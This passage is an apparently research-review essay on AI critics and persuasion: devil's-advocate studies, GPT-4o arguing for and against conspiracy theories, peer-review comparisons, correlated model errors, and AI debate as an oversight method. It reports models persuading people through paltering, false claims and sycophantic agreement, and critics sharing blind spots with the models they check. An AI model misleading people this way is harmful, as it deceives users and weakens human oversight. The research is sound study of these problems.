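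Even if the advantage is real, it only weakly supports Mill. The supposed humans were a communication student, a journalist and a social worker in training, and one cover story was about training journalists to discuss complicated topics. Somebody practising a difficult conversation is closer to a devil's advocate than to an opponent who badly wants to convert you. Participants seem to have responded to the speaker's apparent fairness, which is different from conviction and may conflict with it.

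DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested that conflict more directly. They had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with GPT-4.1. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced the model's effect by 28%.

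People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. Mill hoped that a sincere opponent would make people think harder. These participants may have done so, but they put the effort into defending a view that most economists reject. The experiment doesn't test sincerity itself, because a biased speaker can be sincere. It does suggest that people may work harder but learn less when they see a critic as a committed member of the other side.

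### A minority opinion in a model's words

If sincere objections are better but risky to voice, a model might pass them on. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) described a system in which a group member who disagrees with the majority sends the model a private message, and the model rewords it and presents it to the group as its own opinion. *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* compared this arrangement with a model that invented its own counterarguments.

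The experiment divided 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups of four. In each group, three people played senior employees and one played a junior. They discussed decisions such as whom to promote to team leader. The instructions encouraged the seniors to prefer a safe choice and the junior to prefer a bold one, and the junior believed that the seniors' evaluation would affect their pay. Every group held one discussion without AI. In a second discussion, some groups had a version of GPT-4o that made up counterarguments to the majority view. The others had a version that could also reword the junior's private messages, and only the junior knew that it could. Afterwards, the participants rated the discussions on scales from 1 to 7.

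| Juniors' average rating | No AI | Invented counterarguments | Reworded messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The juniors felt worse when the model voiced their own opinions than when it made up objections. The seniors' ratings hardly changed. They saw both versions as an AI that kept disagreeing, and some admitted ignoring it for that reason. One said the words carried less weight because they didn't come from a person. Juniors lost nothing when the seniors ignored an invented objection, but when the AI had reworded a junior's opinion, that junior knew the seniors were ignoring it. One junior had expected the AI to win more recognition for their view and felt intimidated when it didn't.

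Rewording had other drawbacks. The model posted only after every eighth message, so an objection could arrive after the discussion had moved on. Juniors had to decide what to tell the model while also following the conversation, and one complained that the rewording made their idea sound too formal. They also couldn't take credit for a good point or defend it as theirs. When the model invented counterarguments instead, one junior said they no longer felt like the only person who stood out, because the AI also dissented.

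These results concern the dissenter's experience. The task had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show which version led to better decisions. Overall, the final choice matched the seniors' preference 80% of the time. Only about a dozen juniors used each version with AI, and their disagreement was partly an assigned role, although they did rate the bold option highly before the discussion. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether authentic objections have better content than invented ones. It does show that an objection can lose any advantage it gets from being somebody's real view if the audience can't tell that it is.

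### Content, effort and social cost

Mill was probably right that people who believe an objection often argue it better than people who don't. But his point is about the quality of the arguments, and a critic without beliefs can still make good ones. GPT-4o reduced belief in conspiracy theories by finding relevant facts, which didn't require it to hold a view. If a model can find the arguments a believer would use and keep pressing them after a reply, this part of Mill's argument gives no reason to prefer the believer.

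The evidence that sincerity itself matters comes mostly from groups, where it seems to affect how much effort people put into dealing with the disagreement. A colleague who really disagrees has to be won over or outvoted, so the others have a reason to search for information and share what they know. They have less reason to do so when they can wait for a devil's advocate to finish or scroll past a model's objection. This would explain why a devil's advocate did worse even when everyone knew that the advocate believed the objection. It would also explain why labels often matter little when one person talks to one model, since no group has to reach agreement. However, none of these experiments tested the explanation directly, and Ballot and colleagues' results show that labels can matter in a private conversation too.

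An objection might also gain force from the risk of raising it, since somebody who objects despite the risk of becoming unpopular shows that they take the objection seriously. A model risks nothing. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), people turn to devil's advocates because they want the stimulation of dissent without the conflict and dislike it causes. But the writer Ozan Varol (2018) reports that groups rated devil's advocates and authentic dissenters as about equally likeable. If so, the authentic dissenter's greater influence can't be due to a greater loss of popularity. This is thin evidence, and dissenters can lose more than likeability. The risk clearly affects whether anyone speaks at all, and there a model has an advantage, since it can raise an objection that a junior employee would keep to themselves.

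A better test of sincerity would give people the same objections from the same model but vary what they are told about its instructions. One group would be told that the model had assessed their answer and found it wrong, and the other that it had been instructed to object to every answer. The second group would be right to ignore the mere fact that the model had objected, because it would have objected to a correct answer too.

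## Do people revise their beliefs when a model objects?

*Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions* describes two experiments in which researchers assigned a model to disagree with people. The 807 adults who took part made 4,564 predictions about how likely various events were. They explained their reasoning for each prediction to the model, which either criticised or supported it, and then they predicted again. Predictions suit this test because their outcomes eventually become known, so researchers can tell whether a revision corrected an error or introduced one. The researchers preregistered the second experiment, recording their plans in advance, and gave its participants an incentive.

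People whose first prediction was wrong ended up more accurate if the model had disagreed with them than if it had supported them, mainly because they more often revised their prediction toward the actual outcome. But when the first prediction was accurate, talking to a model made it worse.

A model could produce this pattern without knowing anything about the events. Someone who gives a bill an 80% chance of passing might lower her prediction to 60% after reading the model's reasons why it could fail. The change makes her prediction more accurate if the bill fails and less accurate if it passes. A critic that always disagreed would therefore help people who were wrong and harm people who were right, much as imagining a disagreeing friend helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones. There would be better evidence that the model's objections are sound if they moved wrong predictions further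 than right ones made with equal confidence.

The disagreeing model's advantage is also relative to a model that agreed. An agreeing model may make people surer of their mistakes, so some of the advantage could come from the harm that agreement does. The comparison is still realistic, because chatbots tend to agree with people. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that, on one set of requests for advice, models affirmed the people asking 48% more than humans did.

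### How often people start out wrong

Whether disagreement helps overall depends on how many predictions were wrong to begin with. In an invented example, a model's disagreement leads people to change 30% of their wrong predictions to right ones and 20% of their right predictions to wrong ones. If 60 out of 100 predictions start out wrong, 18 become right and 8 become wrong, a net gain of 10. If only 20 start out wrong, 6 become right and 16 become wrong, a net loss of 10. If 40 start out wrong, 12 change in each direction and the total stays the same.

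Let w be the share of predictions that start out wrong, c the share of those that the model's objections correct, and m the share of initially right predictions that they make wrong. The objections improve accuracy overall when wc > (1 − w)m, or equivalently when w > m/(c + m). The same model can therefore help beginners but make experts less accurate, because beginners start out wrong more often.

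Probabilities complicate this, because an 80% prediction isn't simply right or wrong. A common way to score a prediction is to square its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. When the woman moves from 80% to 60%, her score falls from 0.64 to 0.36 if the bill fails and rises from 0.04 to 0.16 if it passes. Moving to 60% improves her average score if the events she rates at 80% happen less than 70% of the time. So a critic with no knowledge of politics can improve overconfident people's forecasts by making them less sure.

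An earlier experiment gives another reason not to take better forecasts as proof of good advice. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult a model. The researchers designed one model to give high-quality advice and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events usually happen). Both models improved accuracy by 24–28% over a control group, whose older model gave no numerical predictions. However, both were advisers rather than critics.

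One proposal accompanying the disagreement experiments is to tailor the model's response to how accurate the first prediction is likely to be. A forecaster's past record might give a rough idea of that. But a system that knew which particular predictions were wrong could simply correct them.

### Conspiracy theories in both directions

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 Turbo argue with 2,190 people who believed conspiracy theories. According to *AI Might Actually Change Minds About Conspiracy Theories*, participants' belief fell by 20% on average after three rounds of dialogue, and the effect was still there two months later. Objections have the best chance of working when everyone who hears them is wrong, which was roughly the case in this study.

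Gupta, in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, reports that people changed their beliefs less if the theory was central to their worldview. A professional fact-checker found none of the model's responses inaccurate and only 0.8% possibly misleading. But Gupta also quotes Jan-Philipp Stein, a media psychologist, who doubts that conspiracy theorists would start such a conversation, since they are among the people least likely to trust AI.

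In these experiments, the model argued only against the theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also tested arguments for conspiracy theories in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In three preregistered experiments, 2,724 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about (a rating between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100). GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory.

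| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief after arguments against the theory | Change in belief after arguments for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.7 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.2 | +4.8 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at increasing belief in a conspiracy theory as at reducing it. OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference, because the standard model argued for the theories just as readily. The largest changes in belief showed some sign of an advantage for truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 8% when it argued for it.

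People's own impressions would not have protected them, because they rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. Their trust in AI also rose more when it argued for the theory. Costello and colleagues point out that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so arguments for the theory also validated their suspicions.

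Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the harmful effect by more than half and left the helpful one almost intact. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model did not really do so, and belief fell by 14.4 points. It often began by arguing for the theory, then turned against it as it brought up accurate facts. Even when the model kept arguing for the theory, its effect was only a third of the standard version's.

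The model still had some effect. An automated fact-checker gave its claims an average accuracy of 90 out of 100 when it argued for the theories and 91 when it argued against them, so more lying does not explain the effect. The model could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that made them harmless, which psychologists call paltering. Checking each claim separately would not catch this, and a human critic would have to know what context was missing.

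Costello and colleagues also tried to reverse the model's effect by telling participants that it had misled them, then having another instance of the model rebut the false claims in detail. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. This suggests that a later objection can undo the effect of an earlier argument, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The correction came immediately and began by disclosing the deception, whereas outside an experiment somebody would first have to notice it.

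### Objections that people dismiss

In other settings, a model's objections hardly change people's beliefs. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan experiment in which 482 adults considered a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. They chose what to do, rated how strongly they believed in the choice, and then read an AI's response. Agreement made them more confident, but disagreement did not significantly reduce their confidence. People the AI disagreed with were also more likely to see it as machine-like and were less interested in using it for similar conversations.

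People may have been reasonable to stand by their choices, because the dilemmas had no right answer. But if agreement raises confidence and disagreement leaves it unchanged, occasional criticism won't balance out a chatbot's usual agreement. Even people who receive equal amounts of both will grow more confident.

Disagreeing with people can also make a critic seem biased to them. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, reports that participants in three experiments saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the study by Costello and colleagues, however, participants considered the model about equally unbiased whichever side it took.

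The subject probably explains part of the contrast. A model can produce facts about the moon landing that the listener has never heard, but few facts could settle whether to forgive a partner. The Michigan participants also read a single response instead of having a conversation, and they had just committed to a choice, while those who discussed conspiracy theories had said they were unsure. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

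### Objecting to an AI's advice or to the majority

People often discuss AI advice with colleagues at work, where a critic in the group can object to either the AI's recommendation or the majority's view. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared these two kinds of objection in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. They used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but the design is still useful because it is close to proposer-critic debate with people as judges.

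The experiment put 350 people into 120 small groups. Each group predicted whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made individual predictions, then saw the prediction of a separate AI system called RiskComp, discussed the case, and decided the group's prediction by majority vote. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately excluded Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult offences from RiskComp's training data. On the cases in the experiment, RiskComp was right about 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others.

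Some groups had no critic. In the rest, GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority. It either made three short criticisms at the start or joined the discussion and answered members who took the side it opposed. Participants knew its job was to object, and a red skull marked its messages.

Only the critic that argued with members about RiskComp's prediction made groups significantly more accurate. The improvement was 0.135 standard deviations, probably no more than 7 percentage points, and only just reached statistical significance. The experiment compared four kinds of critic on several measures, so a result this marginal could easily be luck. The critics that opposed the majority had no significant effect on how well groups used RiskComp's advice.

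This may be partly because objecting to the majority can mean defending the AI. Each case had only two possible answers. If most members expected a defendant to reoffend and RiskComp predicted that he wouldn't, a critic of the majority had to argue for RiskComp's answer. If the majority agreed with RiskComp, the critic had to argue against RiskComp's answer. The critic therefore didn't consistently push groups to examine the AI's advice.

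Chiang and colleagues found that even the successful critic helped groups mainly with the kinds of cases in RiskComp's training data, and not with the Black defendants RiskComp was usually wrong about, where groups most needed help. Objecting to every recommendation doesn't help a group tell which ones to reject. To do that, the critic would have needed to detect that RiskComp was unreliable for a particular kind of defendant.

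Members of the groups that had argued with this critic performed best, but they gave the lowest ratings of their own performance and teamwork. A company that chose critics by asking employees which discussions went well might therefore reject the only effective one.

### Debate champions and canvassers

None of these experiments compared the model with a skilled human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader who supported it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human, though Boissin and colleagues found that knowing this often makes little difference.

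For their human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters vote on which policies to argue for and paid them to research the issues for about eight hours. The best persuader could win £1,000. The researchers also ran a three-week tournament to find the most persuasive members of the public, and hired professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

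Ordinary members of the public moved people 4.7 points more than a non-political conversation did, canvassers 6.9, tournament winners 7.2 and debaters 8.3. The models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, moved them about 13 points more. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

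The debaters then practised against the model that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasiveness rose to 9.7 points, an improvement that could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people the researchers assessed individually did better than the models' average.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a canvasser, even though the canvassers' firm had spent years raising money for the same charity.

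These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. They also found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The results apply only to written conversations between strangers, in which typing speed matters a lot. Nobody could paste in text, so debaters could not use prepared answers.

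### Persuasive power and good criticism

Speed explained most of the difference between the models and the debaters. The models averaged 294 words per reply and wrote them almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write as briefly and slowly as debaters, the models did no better than the debaters who had practised against them.

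With the extra words, the models made about 37 factual claims per conversation instead of 12. Across the groups of humans and models, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims also seem to have contributed. People were hardly any more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the claims were false.

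A critic needs only one good claim to point out a flaw, as with the faulty sorting program. Making 37 claims in a quarter of an hour is a different skill, and it leaves listeners less time to check each one. We therefore can't tell from Hackenburg and colleagues' results whether the models understood the policies better than the debaters did or would have found more mistakes in a bad argument. The policy questions had no correct answers, so the experiments couldn't measure accuracy gain.

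A more persuasive critic can be less useful if it argues for the correct side less often. If a critic moves people by s points, is equally persuasive on both sides, and argues for the correct side a fraction r of the time, people move toward the truth by s(2r − 1) points on average. For example, using invented values of r, a debater who moves people by 8 points and is on the right side 75% of the time brings them 4 points closer to the truth on average, while a model that moves them by 13 points but is on the right side only 60% of the time brings them 2.6 points closer. If a critic is right half the time, its persuasiveness makes no difference on average, and if it is right less often, greater persuasiveness does more harm.

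If true arguments persuade better than false ones, a model assigned a side at random would move people toward the truth on average. Costello and colleagues' results allow an estimate of this effect, assuming that the conspiracy theories were false. With its side chosen at random, the standard GPT-4o would have moved people toward the truth by an average of only 0.5 points. Instructing it to use accurate arguments would have raised that to 3.2 points, even though the instruction made it less persuasive overall. This advantage depends on the available facts favouring the truth, and it would shrink on questions where a model can mislead people without saying anything false.

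## Do models raise the objections that human critics would raise?

A model can be bad at predicting people's objections and still be good at finding flaws, as current models seem to be. A town council planning a bridge might want either ability. It might ask a model for objections to learn what residents will say at the public meeting. If the model correctly predicts that they will complain about noise, it has helped the council prepare, even if the bridge would be silent. The council might also want to find anything wrong with the design, including a weak joint that no resident would think of.

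### Predicting how people respond

Researchers have mostly tested whether models can predict which objections change people's minds, not which ones people raise. This evidence is indirect, but a model that can't predict which arguments would convince someone probably can't predict which ones that person would use.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, weight-loss drugs and penalty shootouts. For each topic, people rated a statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", read three Reddit comments, and rated the statement again. The researchers then had six models simulate each participant, giving them the participant's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first rating, along with the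 same comments.

Predictions of the second rating were off by an average of 0.64 points for the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.90 for the worst, Llama 3.3 70B. For five of the six models, errors in opposite directions roughly cancelled out, so checking only the group average would have missed most of the error. GPT-5 Mini's predicted group average was off by only 0.01 points, but its predictions for individuals were off by 0.82 on average.

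People were also much more likely than the models to keep their original rating, but those who changed it tended to change it by more. An average error below one point is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that predicted no change for anyone would have been exactly right about everyone who kept their rating.

Participants also ranked the comments by how convincing they were. The models' rankings were almost unrelated to theirs, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.02, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. People disagreed so much that no single ranking could have matched everyone's, but the models ranked much the same comments highly whichever person they were role-playing.

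In a further test on three of the models, leaving out the person's demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference. Giving the models the person's first rating mattered much more. When they had to guess it, all six models got both that rating and the second one wrong for the group as a whole. A model asked to object as an absent colleague would often has to make the same guess, because the user can describe the colleague but doesn't know what the colleague thinks of the proposal.

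*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one was marked as having changed the poster's mind. Each model played the poster and judged each reply separately.

The best model, GPT-5.5, was wrong 41% of the time, and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, 46%. Guessing would have been wrong half the time, since half the replies had succeeded. On Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.08 and 0.18.

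Some models were too easy to persuade and others too hard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three-quarters of the replies that had failed to persuade the poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of those that had succeeded. When the researchers asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight underestimated how often replies persuaded the poster. The error is hard to correct because its direction depends on the model and the wording of the question.

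Replies that used different words from the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models. Chen and colleagues infer that new ideas sway people more than they sway models, although counting shared words is a crude way to measure novelty. If they are right, a model that picks the objection it rates most convincing will tend to pick one close to what the person has already said. People also accepted 42% of purely emotional replies and models accepted 24%, but there were only about 60 such replies.

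Some of the disagreement may be due to the data rather than the models. Some posters changed their minds only after further discussion, and the data counted the reply that started that discussion as a failure. The models also had no information about the posters beyond the post itself.

### A group without its strongest views

Suppose three of ten residents strongly oppose the bridge, three strongly support it, and four don't mind either way. A model that simulates ten roughly neutral people gets the average right but leaves out the three who would have come to the meeting to object.

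Pohl and colleagues found that, with a couple of exceptions, the models flattened the range of ratings this way, giving too many neutral ratings and too few at either end of the scale, especially when they had to guess people's first ratings. Other researchers have found models more extreme than people, for example in moral judgments, but those models' answers also clustered around a few values. Using several models may not restore the range. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with people, with kappas between 0.19 and 0.55.

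### Flaws in summaries and code

A model can look for flaws without imitating any human critic. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). People found about 50% more flaws when they could read the models' criticisms. The criticisms also helped them find flaws that human writers had deliberately put into summaries to mislead readers.

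Two years later, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained models to critique computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, they report that these critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. When the code contained naturally occurring model errors, people preferred the critic's review to a human's 63% of the time. But the critics also invented bugs, which can mislead programmers into changing code that works. Teams of one contractor and one critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

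More recently, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) tested its own reviewing system on 783 errors that a model had inserted into published AI papers. The system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model that wrote a review from a single prompt. It did worst on errors about a paper's significance, catching 45%. A model also judged whether each review had caught the error, and errors that a model inserts may be unusually easy for other models to spot.

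People can be bad at finding flaws. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted. GPT-4 could identify some such flaws.

### Peer review

Scientific journals already collect objections from several reviewers of the same paper, so their reviews can be used to test whether a model can take a person's place. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to assess human and model reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

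| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best human reviewers, but a larger share of their criticisms were significant. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2 beat the best humans by more than chance would explain. The rules may have helped the models, which could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to quote evidence for each. Human reviewers made almost nine on average, and minor points in a long list lower the share that are significant. Significance is also partly subjective, and two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

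The models' characteristic mistakes weren't simply due to ignorance. One objection was that a particle-physics paper didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis, although that is normal for experiments at CERN. Another was that an air-pollution paper had failed to correct a known bias, although the paper included several lines and an equation on the correction. But the models also read the code that came with papers, which one of the scientists admitted to rarely doing because it takes so long.

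### How much two reviewers should overlap

To compare the content of reviews, researchers have to decide when two objections are the same. If one reviewer says that a graph has no error bars and another says that its colours are hard to read, they have criticised the same part of the paper but made different objections. Kim, Yoon and colleagues counted two criticisms as overlapping only if they were the same complaint about the same thing. They used a model to compare the criticisms, checked its output against 164 pairs they had labelled themselves, and adjusted the results for the model's errors.

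A single model raised 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, and another human reviewer raised 26%. Human reviewers mostly find different problems, so even a perfect substitute for one of them would miss about three-quarters of what another found. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) also reports that GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlapped with each other.

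A model and a person aren't interchangeable even when their criticisms overlap equally with a human reviewer's. The models commented on 64% of the things a human reviewer had criticised, compared with 44% for another human, but the models often had a different complaint. About a quarter of the models' criticisms matched nothing that any human reviewer had said. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, though they rated them highly significant slightly less often than the criticisms that humans had also made.

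Newer models are not clearly better at anticipating human reviewers. On a benchmark that Kim, Yoon and colleagues built from 78 papers, Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39% of the human reviewers' best points, compared with 38% for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 raised 27%, down from 32% for GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.4 was allowed fifteen criticisms instead of five, its share rose to 42%, so it had missed some points because of the limit.

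### Trials at conferences

AAAI, a large AI conference, tried model reviews on live submissions in 2025. Biswas and colleagues, who built the system, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. They surveyed authors and the committee members who assess papers. Of the committee members who replied, 47% said the AI review had found problems that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

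Other trials tested how models affect human reviewers. Kim, Deng and colleagues describe one at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, in which a model commented on people's reviews. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews, which became longer and more informative.

Kim, Deng and colleagues ran their own trial at another such conference, ICML, in 2026. They randomly assigned some reviewers to a rule that banned models and others to a rule that let them use models to understand papers and polish text. The two groups' papers had almost the same acceptance rates, 27.0% and 26.5%. Neither rule let reviewers use models to criticise the papers, so the trial can't show whether the models' objections would have helped. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model anyway, which would have made the groups more alike.

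Human reviews appear to be becoming less varied. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of problems they share, divided by the number in the review with fewer problems. At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. A third review of a paper added 6.12 new problems in 2026 and 5.46 in 2027.

Across those two years, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as model-written overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. But the detector also flags about 40% of human reviews that a model has only polished, and overlap rose among unflagged reviews too, so Gusev doesn't claim to have shown that models caused the increase. Models also extracted and matched the criticisms and wrote the paper's code and text, so the result needs an independent check.

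### Many objections from one critic

Suppose a critic misses a certain kind of flaw 40% of the time. If three critics miss it independently, all three will do so only about 6% of the time. Three copies with the same blind spot will all miss it 40% of the time, however many other objections they raise, so using three of them tests a claim for that flaw no better than using one.

Objections from different companies' models overlap more than those from different human reviewers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another, and found that 3.4% of the pairs matched when both reviewers were human and 20.9% when both were models. Part of this difference arises because the models' reviews were shorter. Two identical lists of four criticisms match in 4 of 16 pairs (25%), but two identical lists of eight match in 8 of 64 (12.5%). The human reviews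 were about twice as long, so length could explain a twofold difference but not a sixfold one.

The three models together raised 46% of a human reviewer's criticisms. If each model had missed 73% of them independently of the others, together they would have raised 1 − 0.73³, or about 61%. Three people's criticisms would probably overlap more than chance too, because some flaws are obvious to everyone. Still, replacing all the human reviewers with models would lose much more variety than replacing just one, which loses little.

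In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviewers' scores for papers correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. Some of the AI reviewers' objections hardly depended on the paper. Claude used the words "how does the method handle" in reviews of 22% of papers, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. Better design may make AI reviews more varied. The system described in *ScholarPeer* (2026), whose agents search the research literature along different routes, scored 0.31 on a measure of review variety, compared with at most 0.25 for simpler systems and 0.43 for human committees.

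In proposals for overseeing AI, the most important blind spots are those a critic shares with the model it criticises. The nearest evidence comes from models that answered the same questions separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and more so when they are accurate or have features in common. More capable critics may therefore be more likely to share the mistakes of the models they check.

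*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports results for fifteen models on a multiple-choice test. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A critic doesn't need a majority, so on nearly every question some model could have objected to a wrong answer and offered the right one. The judge would still have had to work out which model to believe, and with fifteen models some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses.

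The 87% also covers only cases where both models answered incorrectly, so it isn't the chance that a critic would share another model's mistake. Suppose a critic would fail 60% of the questions that the other model got wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer in 87% of those cases, it shares 52% of the other model's mistakes. In another 8%, it gives a different wrong answer, but its disagreement might still prompt the judge to look more closely.

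A model can sometimes find a mistake that it would have made itself. Saunders and colleagues' models found flaws in their own summaries, and on most tasks larger models were better at this. But the measurements also suggested that even large models could detect a flaw and still leave it out of their criticism.

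## What do proposals for AI debate expect of a model critic?

Debate gives a critic a reason to mention the flaws it notices. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models compete to convince a judge, so a debater that keeps quiet about a flaw in its opponent's answer misses a chance to win.

### The 2018 game

The debaters choose their own answers and may even give the same one. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

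The debaters follow one line of argument rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. A debater that switches to a better answer halfway through loses. The judge therefore sees a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree only if both debaters made their best moves. Bob's failure to challenge a point, for example, supports it only if he would have found any flaw it had.

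Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They present this as something to test, and say it may be true in some settings and not in others. If it is true, they hope that training will bring the debaters to an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy, and that both will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

Judges also have to accept that refuting one of the opponent's points should be enough to win, even if the others still look convincing, because otherwise the debate would have to cover every branch of the tree. Irving and colleagues expect some people to find this rule unnatural. It also fits badly with arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, so they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece. A critic could then attack a weak point only if the opponent had overstated it.

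Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels, while the debaters saw the whole image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could not falsify. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, it was right 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance and 74.4% if it didn't. Many of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest one couldn't show the blank space that ruled out an 8.

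### Choosing the step to check

A critic can save the judge a lot of work by choosing what to check. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are six. The judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to test them all. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and Bob, the critic, picks that half. They repeat this until only one number is left, which the judge tests.

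| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

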